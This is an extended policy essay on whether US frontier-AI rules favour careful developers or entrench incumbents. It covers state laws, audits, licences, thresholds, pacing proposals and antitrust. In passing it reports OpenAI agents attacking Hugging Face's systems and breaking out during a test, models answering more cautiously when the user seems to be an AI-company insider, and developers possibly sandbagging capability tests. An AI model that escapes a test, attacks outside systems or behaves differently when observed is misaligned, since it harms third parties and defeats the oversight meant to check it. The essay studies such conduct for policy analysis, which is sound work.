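The state laws cost frontier developers so little that a company can support one without giving up much. A large company's support is consistent both with the claim that regulation favours careful developers and with the claim that it entrenches incumbents. Opposition is slightly better evidence, since a company has little reason to fight a bill it expects to protect it. The best evidence is the details of what a company asks for and what it does at its own expense.

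### Who backed which state bill

The first major fight was over California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that frontier risks were a matter for the federal government. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with all three, supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, such as dropping a proposed state agency and relying more on penalties after a disaster than on prescribed precautions. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August 2024 Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month.

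Most of the largest developers opposed SB 1047, which suggests they did not expect it to entrench them. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, on behalf of start-ups, so the dispute did not set big companies against small ones. Incumbents and start-up investors may both have thought the bill too expensive, or the investors may have feared that Meta would stop giving its models away.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before it passed. OpenAI and Meta did not, though both spoke well of it after Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him in August to treat developers as compliant if they had already agreed to follow Europe's code of practice or to let the federal government test their models.

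New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worried that an early version could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor infractions, which he considered a real risk to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower version in December, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it. OpenAI had opposed a state frontier AI bill 16 months earlier, but the bills had since become lighter, which may explain its shift better than a change in its views.

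### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Regulatory capture is when a regulator ends up serving the industry it regulates, as Stigler thought regulators generally do. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups.

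Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

This answers only part of the accusation. Anthropic wants the start-ups that buy Claude to prosper, but it has no commercial reason to protect a competitor that trains its own frontier model. Lawfare notes that Amodei's other writing also repeatedly calls for fewer hurdles for small companies that are not working at the frontier, which again leaves out the ones that might threaten Anthropic. The revenue threshold is the better reply, because it also spares a newcomer at the frontier until its sales are substantial.

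Start-up founders have made the accusation more broadly. At a June 2026 round table sponsored by the American Innovators Network, Creed co-founder Dmitri Mirakyan complained that people often try to use regulation to raise the barrier to entry, according to Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech*. An adviser to the network said start-ups felt shut out of policymaking. The complaint about being shut out is easier to support than the claim about costs, since the White House negotiated its August framework with leading companies in private.

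Some critics of Anthropic and OpenAI want more regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

### A test of motives

A company that wants protection from newcomers should favour low thresholds, expensive paperwork and licences. One that wants a level playing field should favour high thresholds, checks on how safe models actually are, and duties that apply to rivals of its own size. The table applies this test to three proposals.

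| Proposal | Who is covered | Could the government stop a release? | What the test suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's Senate testimony for OpenAI, May 2023 | Developers above some level of capability | Yes, by refusing a licence | Mixed: a high threshold, but a licence |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint, June 2026 | Not defined | No | Undecided until someone sets the threshold |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Models above 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe is significant | Mostly a level field, with two exceptions |

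OpenAI's blueprint would base a federal law on the three state laws and prevent states from regulating the same risks. According to Khan (2026), *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, large developers would need an annual independent audit, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.

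OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that the rules should not lock the industry's present structure into law. Khan replies that the blueprint does not ensure this. The audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up crossing into the frontier tier, and the effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays. If the threshold were $500 million in revenue, the cost would be small by comparison. If it were 10^25 operations with no revenue test, a start-up with a $7 million training run might have to pay for an audit that, at the $2 million price assumed earlier, costs nearly 30% as much as the run.

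Apart from its effect on entry, the blueprint could also weaken regulation. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure some of the risks it covers, such as loss of control. If Congress cancelled the state laws before the federal evaluations worked, developers would have fewer duties than they do now, and those that had spent the least on safety would gain the most. A company might therefore support a federal law because it wants fewer rules, a motive the test leaves out.

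Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts OpenAI's praise for the state laws with a political fund, partly financed by its president, Greg Brockman, that is trying to override state AI laws. The two aims differ less than they seem, because the blueprint would also override state laws. The important difference is whether Congress would first enact duties at least as strong as the state duties it removed.

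In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what a model can do, including tests before release, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The Euronews headline *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) exaggerates the change, since OpenAI's June blueprint already included a mandatory evaluation. Basing rules on capability is consistent with a level playing field, because they could also cover a distilled model that falls below a compute threshold.

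OpenAI then broadened its requests in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of cybersecurity proposals. It asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. Some of those companies are tiny, but including them is only weak evidence that OpenAI wants protection from competitors, because a small company with poor security can also endanger others.

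Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for penalties tied to worldwide revenue, which would weigh about equally on large and small companies. Anthropic also wants an independent evaluator to review each developer's tests. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one, which would make it harder for a careless developer to pass as a careful one.

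The first exception is the threshold at which the rules apply. Anthropic's framework would impose every duty on a start-up that had spent over $1 billion on AI research but had almost no revenue, while the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would largely exempt it. Well-funded newcomers are the most likely to challenge Anthropic, but they can also build models as dangerous as Anthropic's, so a company that cared only about safety would want the rules to cover them too.

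The power to block a release is the other exception, because a newcomer whose only model was blocked would have nothing to sell. OpenAI's evaluator could not block anything, so it would be easier on entrants. Still, a company that believes its industry may cause a catastrophe would want somebody to have the power to block releases.

Google and Meta have made fewer detailed requests, so there is less evidence to test. Their opposition to SB 1047 looks like an attempt to avoid costs rather than impose them on others. xAI is harder to classify. Musk supported SB 1047 when xAI was a newcomer, which goes against the view that frontier rules obviously harm entrants. However, Musk was very rich and had warned about AI for years.

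The test works best against the simple version of the regulatory capture argument, that big developers ask for rules only they can afford to follow. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has asked for heavy paperwork for all developers. But the test can't identify a careful incumbent's motives, because the company would propose much the same rules whether it wanted safer competitors or fewer competitors.

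### Proposals to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test unrelated to the company.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which banking supervisors sometimes have at banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

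Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the request. The company had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

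Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its form. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a capability scale, its rival's scores 80, and both developers improve by 20 points a month. If a rule limits everyone to 10 points a month, the rival stays 20 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. If the rule instead bars each developer from going beyond 120 until it has proved its safeguards, the leader reaches that ceiling after one month and the rival after two, so the lead disappears while both do their safety work.

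OpenAI has since proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of progress. If Karpf is right about who is ahead, each company's proposal suits its own position. That may be a coincidence, and OpenAI has left the exact thresholds open, but legislators should ask how any limit on the pace of progress would affect a developer that is behind.

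In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the idea into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats, who are more open to regulation, take control of Congress in January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Competitors evidently find it easier to welcome a slowdown in principle than to support a particular law.

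OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, proposed common international measurements and incident-reporting protocols for frontier AI, with the United States in the lead. The standards would cover systems that improve themselves, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). Common standards would reduce the cost of complying in several countries, which should help smaller developers most in proportion to their revenue. They could also favour whichever company's testing methods became the standard. Khan raises a similar worry about the June blueprint, under which the federal centre would develop its methods with the firms it evaluates.

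### The antitrust exemption

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and agreeing to delay new products looks very much like doing so. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

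The earlier example of two identical firms shows why agreements between competitors are legally suspect. When the firms compete, each sells 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 900. If they agree to sell only 22.5 units each, the price rises to 55 and each earns about 1,013. They could call the agreement a safety measure without making anything safer. AI developers that agreed to release models less often would also save on training and could keep charging for their old models.

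But an agreement like this doesn't keep anyone out. A price of 55 would attract a third firm, which could sell as much as it liked. Similarly, if only the leading AI developers slowed down, a newcomer or a Chinese competitor would find it easier to catch up. The slowdown would entrench the leaders only if the government also imposed it on outsiders, which it would have to do if the aim were to prevent a catastrophe. The exemption therefore mainly endangers customers, and a binding limit on development speed is the greater danger to entrants.

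Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, makes the broadest case against the exemption in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She thinks AI companies want immunity from antitrust law, a regulator of their own and an end to state laws because all three would free them from ordinary law. She believes that new regulators are easier to control than old ones, and that companies allowed to collude would form a cartel strong enough to escape the pressure of lawsuits. She would rather strengthen liability, because investors avoid products that could lead to enormous damages. She would also let states and private citizens enforce the law, so that companies could not escape it by capturing one federal agency.

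The companies don't all make the same demands, though Teachout treats them as if they did. Anthropic, for example, opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Even then, it would leave states free to regulate other matters, such as child safety. Teachout's argument against the exemption is stronger, because companies can share safety information without one. The main remaining reason to want an exemption is to allow agreements on pace, which are the agreements most likely to harm customers.

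Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law is already enough to distinguish narrow safety cooperation from a cartel or the agencies need to publish clearer guidance. Guidance would give a careful developer much of the certainty it needs, and courts could still punish a cartel disguised as a safety agreement.

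### Whether safety pays today

Amodei claims that a reputation for responsible practices already helps Anthropic, mainly in hiring. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

This is a plausible way for safety to benefit a company commercially, because a few hundred researchers can matter a great deal to a frontier developer, but it is one executive's account of his own company. The benefit shrinks as competitors copy the practice, and it comes only from practices that recruits can see. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If so, only some of its caution has benefited it commercially.

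OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said this weakened its competitive position. It argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI had its own reasons to pause after the attack on Hugging Face, and companies like to present their precautions as sacrifices. Still, two competitors that disagree about much else both say that acting alone puts them at a disadvantage, which is the problem the level-playing-field argument relies on.

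Business customers seem to choose models mainly for performance. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business use, with 32% of the market against 25%. It attributed this largely to how well Claude wrote code. Businesses count some everyday safety as performance, such as not leaking data or deleting files. But testing whether a model would help someone make biological weapons mostly protects people other than the customer.

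Independent ratings loosely fit the idea that safety and commercial success go together. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or worse. The top three were also the commercial leaders in frontier models.

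A sample of eight can't show that safety caused the success. The leaders have more money for safety teams, and more reason to test their models because those models are the most capable. Money alone is not enough, since Meta is one of the richest companies in the world. A better test would be whether customers moved to a developer after its rating rose while its models stayed equally capable, but that would be hard to measure because models change every few months.

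Some AI companies' safety policies make precautions depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said such a commitment made little sense for one company while its competitors raced ahead.

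These companies treat a competitor's carelessness as a reason to lower their own standards, or at least to keep that option open. If safety sold well, they would treat it as an opportunity to win the competitor's customers. Their policies are stronger evidence than their speeches, because the policy changes expose them to criticism. The policies also suggest that a developer may be careful only as long as its rivals let it be, in which case a safety floor would help to keep it careful.

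Embedded evaluators may be a partial exception. Amodei reports that since September Anthropic has begun working with them without waiting for a law. They let outsiders see how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, and they could embarrass it. But evaluators cost far less than a pause in training, so although this commitment shows that Anthropic will accept scrutiny unilaterally, it doesn't show that the company will accept a long delay.

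### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its most visible result is published safety frameworks. Anthropic released one in December 2025 to comply with the law. Counting these frameworks would overstate the law's effect, because 16 AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar documents, and most of the large American developers had done so before SB 53 existed. The law mainly adds a duty to follow the framework, so a large developer can no longer quietly abandon it.

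That duty led to a dispute almost at once. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act by themselves for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been unclear. Only California's attorney general can sue a company under the law, so the accusation had no legal force by itself. The dispute shows how precise promises can count against a careful company, because they give critics something to check.

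Incident reports are harder to judge, because companies send them to the state in confidence. California's first public summary, which will combine the reports without naming companies, is due in 2027. The attack on Hugging Face raises doubts about how much the summary will contain. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt in the attack. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models broke out during a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this provision applies.

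Europe has had a similar problem. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Nor has it said whether it told European regulators about a breach of an Australian government health portal the next month. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. A reporting duty with unclear limits helps whichever company interprets it most narrowly, and a careful developer that reports everything will appear to have the most accidents.

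SB 53's effects on safety spending and market entry matter most to the two claims, and published frameworks are not evidence of either. Suppose a developer doubles its safety budget from $50 million to $100 million in a year when its total spending triples from $5 billion to $15 billion. Safety's share of its spending falls from 1% to 0.67%. Neither change can be attributed to SB 53 from these figures alone, because the developer might have made the same choices without it. Developers would also have to define safety spending in the same way for their figures to be comparable.

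The law's effect on entry is also hard to measure. A newcomer needs years to raise money and obtain chips, so most companies that reach the frontier in 2026 made their plans before Newsom signed the law. Investors in the companies that gave up rarely publish their reasons. With five to eight companies covered and less than a year of data, even a careful study could detect only a very large effect.

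## Rules that set a minimum: disclosure, audits, standards and licences

A government can make developers publish information, submit to audits, meet a safety standard or wait for a licence. Whether such a rule favours careful developers or entrenches incumbents depends partly on how much of the cost is fixed, whether a developer gains anything by being safer than the rule requires, and whether a capable entrant can comply. A capable entrant is one that can build a frontier model and make it as safe as the rule demands. The definition includes safety because the rule is meant to stop newcomers whose models are dangerous.

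The table gives rough answers for five designs.

| Design | How much of the cost is fixed | What extra safety earns | Whether a capable entrant can comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nearly all, but the total is small | Something, if outsiders can check the claims | Yes |
| Audits | Most of it | Nothing if the result is only pass or fail | Yes, if it can find and pay an auditor |
| Outcome standards | Mostly the testing | Nothing beyond the standard | Yes, by any method that works |
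| Prescribed methods | Depends on the method | Nothing | Only by adopting the method |
| Licences | Most of it, plus the cost of waiting | Nothing, unless safer developers get faster approval | Only if it can survive the wait |

### Disclosure and the Toxics Release Inventory

Disclosure could reward extra safety because it lets customers, investors and recruits compare developers. Economists have studied this effect most closely in the US Toxics Release Inventory, which has required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures first came out. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose value fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Reported emissions fell by more than 45%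 between 1988 and 1994, and the government called the programme one of its most cost-effective.

*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) gives the inventory much less credit. Bui found that oil refineries' toxic emissions fell largely as a by-product of ordinary rules on other air pollutants. Bui also questioned the share price evidence. The government published every company's figures on the same day, so other news that day could have moved many share prices together. Earlier researchers had treated each company's fall as separate evidence, which made their results look more certain than they were. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices. Bui thought the most likely way disclosure reduced emissions was by giving state and local governments figures they could use to justify stricter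 rules.

Investors also do not reliably reward companies for doing better. According to *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance*, they penalised chemical companies whose emissions rose but did not reward those whose emissions fell. The pattern was reversed for electric utilities. Flammer (2013) found that, over time, the stock market reacted more negatively to companies harming the environment and less positively to companies helping it. A careful company apparently gets less credit as people come to expect good behaviour.

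Disclosure also depends on accurate figures. Companies calculate their own emissions for the inventory, and Bui reports that the government's quality checks covered only about 50 plants. ProPublica once began investigating what looked from the inventory like flagrant pollution and discovered that it had not happened.

Self-reported figures would be an even bigger problem for AI, because a developer that looks harder for dangers finds more of them. Suppose one developer runs 200 tests and reports six failures, while another runs 20 and reports one. A customer who counts failures would choose the second developer, although its model failed 5% of its tests and the first developer's failed 3%. Even those percentages mean little if the first developer chose harder tests. A rule that makes both developers publish their results could punish the more careful one, unless they run the same tests or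 someone independent explains the difference.

*Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) points out that disclosure gives companies a reason to do more than the law requires, but does not guarantee any reduction in pollution. Publishing more detail can also reveal trade secrets. Cohen describes a company official who used public data to reconstruct his own company's production process to within a few percentage points. An AI start-up whose main asset is a new training method has more to fear from this than a rival with a famous brand and millions of customers. If an auditor can inspect the details in confidence and publish only the conclusions, outsiders can check a developer's claims without learning its secrets.

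### Who pays the auditor

Most auditors work for the companies they audit, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must have an environmental audit every year. In the ordinary system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, often for less than the pollution measurements would have cost, and some auditors evidently didn't take them. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory was within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it.

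The experiment covered 473 factories. For half of them, Duflo and colleagues assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Some auditors worked in both halves of the experiment at the same time, and they were also more honest under the new system, so the improvement can't be explained by a different choice of auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed.

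Auditors who will certify anybody also put careful companies at a disadvantage. A clean factory's certificate is then worth no more than a dirty one's, even though the clean factory spent money on equipment that its competitor did not buy.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate what AI audits would cost, though they stress how uncertain the figures are. A basic assessment lasts a few weeks or months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors test a model from outside and mostly accept what the company tells them about itself. A deeper assessment, in which they also examine records, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests, might cost $1 million or more. Continuous monitoring could cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million, this would be 7% of the cost of a $70 million training run and 0.5% of the cost of a $1 billion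 run.

A central fund could solve both the cost problem and the conflict of interest. Suppose five audits cost $10 million in total, and the government pays for them by charging every covered developer the same percentage of its revenue. If those developers together earn $100 billion, the charge is 0.01%. A developer with $50 billion in revenue pays $5 million and one with $50 million pays $5,000, so the audit is no longer a fixed cost for either. Brundage and colleagues list this kind of charge among several options, including payment by insurers, but think there is too little evidence to recommend any one of them yet.

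Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Scarce auditors and familiar methods

Brundage and colleagues think only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. If the largest developers all hire such teams at once, a newcomer may have to wait or pay more. A mandatory audit would then delay the newcomer's release even if its model was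 safe.

Stricter rules for auditors would make them more trustworthy but also scarcer, at least at first. Financial regulators often worry when an auditor gets more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client. An AI auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% from each, and there are hardly more than six frontier developers. California will require AI auditors to register with the state, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules also protect auditors who do the work properly from cheaper ones who don't. This is the level-playing-field argument applied to auditors, and it comes from the industry that would benefit. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai also has a commercial interest, as the head of a company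 that sells accredited AI assurance.

An audit also needs criteria to measure a company against, and Brundage and colleagues say frontier AI has none that are both detailed enough and generally accepted. The obvious source is the leading developers' existing practice, because they have written the longest safety frameworks and worked most with outside evaluators. Those developers would then pass the audit with little extra work. This would be fair if their methods were the best available, but they may simply be the most familiar. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally sceptical of new AI rules, prefers a body like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards, to one like the credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their own securities.

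Most audits also give a careful developer little reason to exceed the criteria. The levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how closely auditors examined a company, not how safe it is. If a developer that barely passes gets the same certificate as one with far better safeguards, customers still can't tell which is safer. Auditors could publish comparable scores instead, but they would first have to agree on what to score.

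### Standards for outcomes and standards for methods

An outcome standard burdens entrants less than a prescribed method, because it lets them use whatever works. But nobody has a good measure of a model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe, partly because catastrophes are rare. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about three in every 1,000 similar tests. Showing with the same confidence that it would fail less than once in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those tested, and somebody trying to misuse the model will look for situations the testers did not consider.

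The model may also behave differently in a test. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by the non-profit laboratory Transluce that kept the task the same but changed who the user appeared to be. Models gave somewhat more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. The differences were small on average, but an inspector can't assume that the public will get the same answers.

Without a good measure of outcomes, regulators tend to require things they can see, such as a written framework, a particular test or a named senior official responsible for safety. These process rules are easy to check, but they can exclude a better method. Suppose established developers train their models on dangerous biology and then use a filter to block harmful questions, while a newcomer removes the dangerous material from its training data, so its model can reveal little. A rule requiring a filter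 would make the newcomer pay to build one that adds almost no protection, while the established developers would pay nothing extra because they already have filters.

The regulator could accept any alternative that is at least as safe as a filter. But the newcomer would then have to prove its method is as safe, which brings back the measurement problem. It would also have to persuade officials who may have seen only the established method. Medical device makers faced a similar burden when they were first to seek approval in a new category.

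*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in the UK. Such regulators generally set broad goals and ask each company to show how it meets them. This would suit the newcomer with the clean training data, provided the regulator employed people who could judge its argument. But a company cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy the regulator. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that clear rules help innovation by reducing uncertainty, which is probably worse for a start-up with money for one attempt than for a company that can revise its application and try again. A regulator can offer both clarity and flexibility by publishing one method it will definitely accept and letting developers make a case for others. This gives entrants a safe route without shutting out those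 that have a new idea.

### The case for licences and the case against

A licence, or any other approval that a developer needs before release, goes further than an audit because it lets the government block the release. Sam Altman and Anthropic have both proposed giving the government this power. The best argument for it is that some harms cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies, and if the model helped someone start an epidemic, fining the developer would not reverse it.

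Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a month-long review would halve that chance. The review would prevent $50 million of damage on average. If a start-up had to keep 10,000 rented chips idle during the review, the wait would cost it $18 million, so society would gain overall. But the start-up wouldn't wait voluntarily, because it can't lose more than the company is worth. If that is $2 billion, the review reduces its own expected loss by only $100,000.

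If the risk is 1 in 100,000 instead, the review prevents only $5 million of damage and isn't worth an $18 million delay. Nobody knows such risks precisely, but the example suggests that a licence makes sense for a few very dangerous models and would be wasteful for most others. A licence also makes more sense for models with published weights. If a developer keeps a model on its own computers, the government can order the developer to switch it off when problems appear, which limits the damage but can't reverse harm already done.

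The case against licences is as much about how officials use their power as about delay. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The restrictions affected two incumbents, so they did not protect them in any simple way. But both companies had the contacts to negotiate and other products to sell in the meantime, and a newcomer might have had neither.

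The framework that the White House agreed with leading companies in August is even harder for a newcomer to deal with. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and lists what the public doesn't know about it, including which models it covers and who has access to the text.

Zephyr Teachout gives the most forceful warning about capture, arguing that companies can control new regulators more easily than old ones. Critics of licensing can also cite Stigler's example of the airline regulator. Even if no company lobbies them, officials have a reason to refuse approval, because they get blamed for approving a dangerous model, while hardly anyone notices a safe one they keep off the market.

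Some executives would prefer the industry to regulate itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed, under the supervision of a government agency. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would promote competition as well as safety testing. Without such an agency, an AI version of FINRA would let existing developers help set the requirements for new ones.

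A government that wants to require licences can reduce these dangers by publishing its criteria, setting a deadline for decisions and letting developers appeal to a court. A deadline helps entrants most if developers can go ahead when officials miss it. But that also gives a careless developer a reason to submit more paperwork than officials can review in time, so the time limit should start only when the application is complete.

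### Which developers a threshold covers

Expensive rules usually apply only above some threshold, and what the threshold measures can matter as much as where it is set. Two invented companies illustrate this. A new laboratory has spent $1.5 billion of investors' money on AI over three years. It has used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that matches the best on the market, and has not sold anything. An established software company earns $3 billion a year and has spent $200 million on AI over the same three years. It trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations two years ago and still makes a good profit from it.

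| Threshold | New laboratory | Established company |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered |
| More than $500 million in annual revenue | Exempt | Covered |
| More than $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Covered | Exempt |
| Model no more than a year behind the best | Covered | Exempt |

A rule based on training compute lets developers know before training whether it will apply to them. But Brundage and colleagues note that developers now get more of a model's ability from later training and from the computing power the model uses while answering. A count of training operations includes none of the computing power used while answering.

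Revenue is easy to check, and it shows whether a company can afford to comply. But it is a poor measure of danger, and here it exempts the more capable model. AI spending is a better measure, because developers have to spend money before they can build anything dangerous. However, it misses a newcomer that reaches the frontier cheaply, and companies can dispute which salaries count as AI research.

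Measured capability is closest to what the rule is meant to control, but a developer learns the result only after training the model and paying for tests. The developer could also try less hard to bring out the model's abilities in those tests. A threshold that compares each model with the best one exempts even an established company's model as soon as it falls behind, even if it can still help somebody make a weapon. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would avoid this problem.

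Combining thresholds can have odd results. The state laws' full duties apply to the company with the old model but not to the new laboratory, and the proposed FRONTIER Act's annual audit would apply to neither. Requiring an audit of any developer with high revenue or high AI spending would cover both.

Regulators might do better to use different measures for different purposes. Compute or spending could determine which developers must have their models tested, the test results could determine which safeguards they need, and revenue could determine how much they pay towards the tests. A new laboratory with little revenue would then have to meet the same safety requirements as other developers but would pay less for testing.

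Legislators also have to decide how to treat existing models. American air pollution rules were stricter for new power plants than for old ones, and a study described by Ambec and colleagues found that the rules led electricity companies to keep older equipment in use. An AI rule that applies only to new models could have the same effect. The established company could keep selling its old model without a review, while every model the laboratory made would need one.

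### One national rule or several state rules

Differing rules hurt small developers most when each state requires its own version of something expensive, such as an audit. This could become a problem as more states take up audits. According to Transparency Coalition, Illinois will require them, California is developing standards and a register of auditors, and Virginia has commissioned a study on licensing auditors. If each state ends up with its own list of approved auditors, a developer may struggle to find an auditor who is on every list.

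A developer normally sells the same model in every state, so in practice it has to meet the strictest state's safety requirements, and the other states' laws add only paperwork. Replacing the state laws with a national law that copied the strictest one would therefore save developers money without reducing safety, and small developers would save the most relative to their revenue. Copying the most lenient law would also save money, but most of the benefit would go to careless developers, which would no longer have to improve their safety practices.

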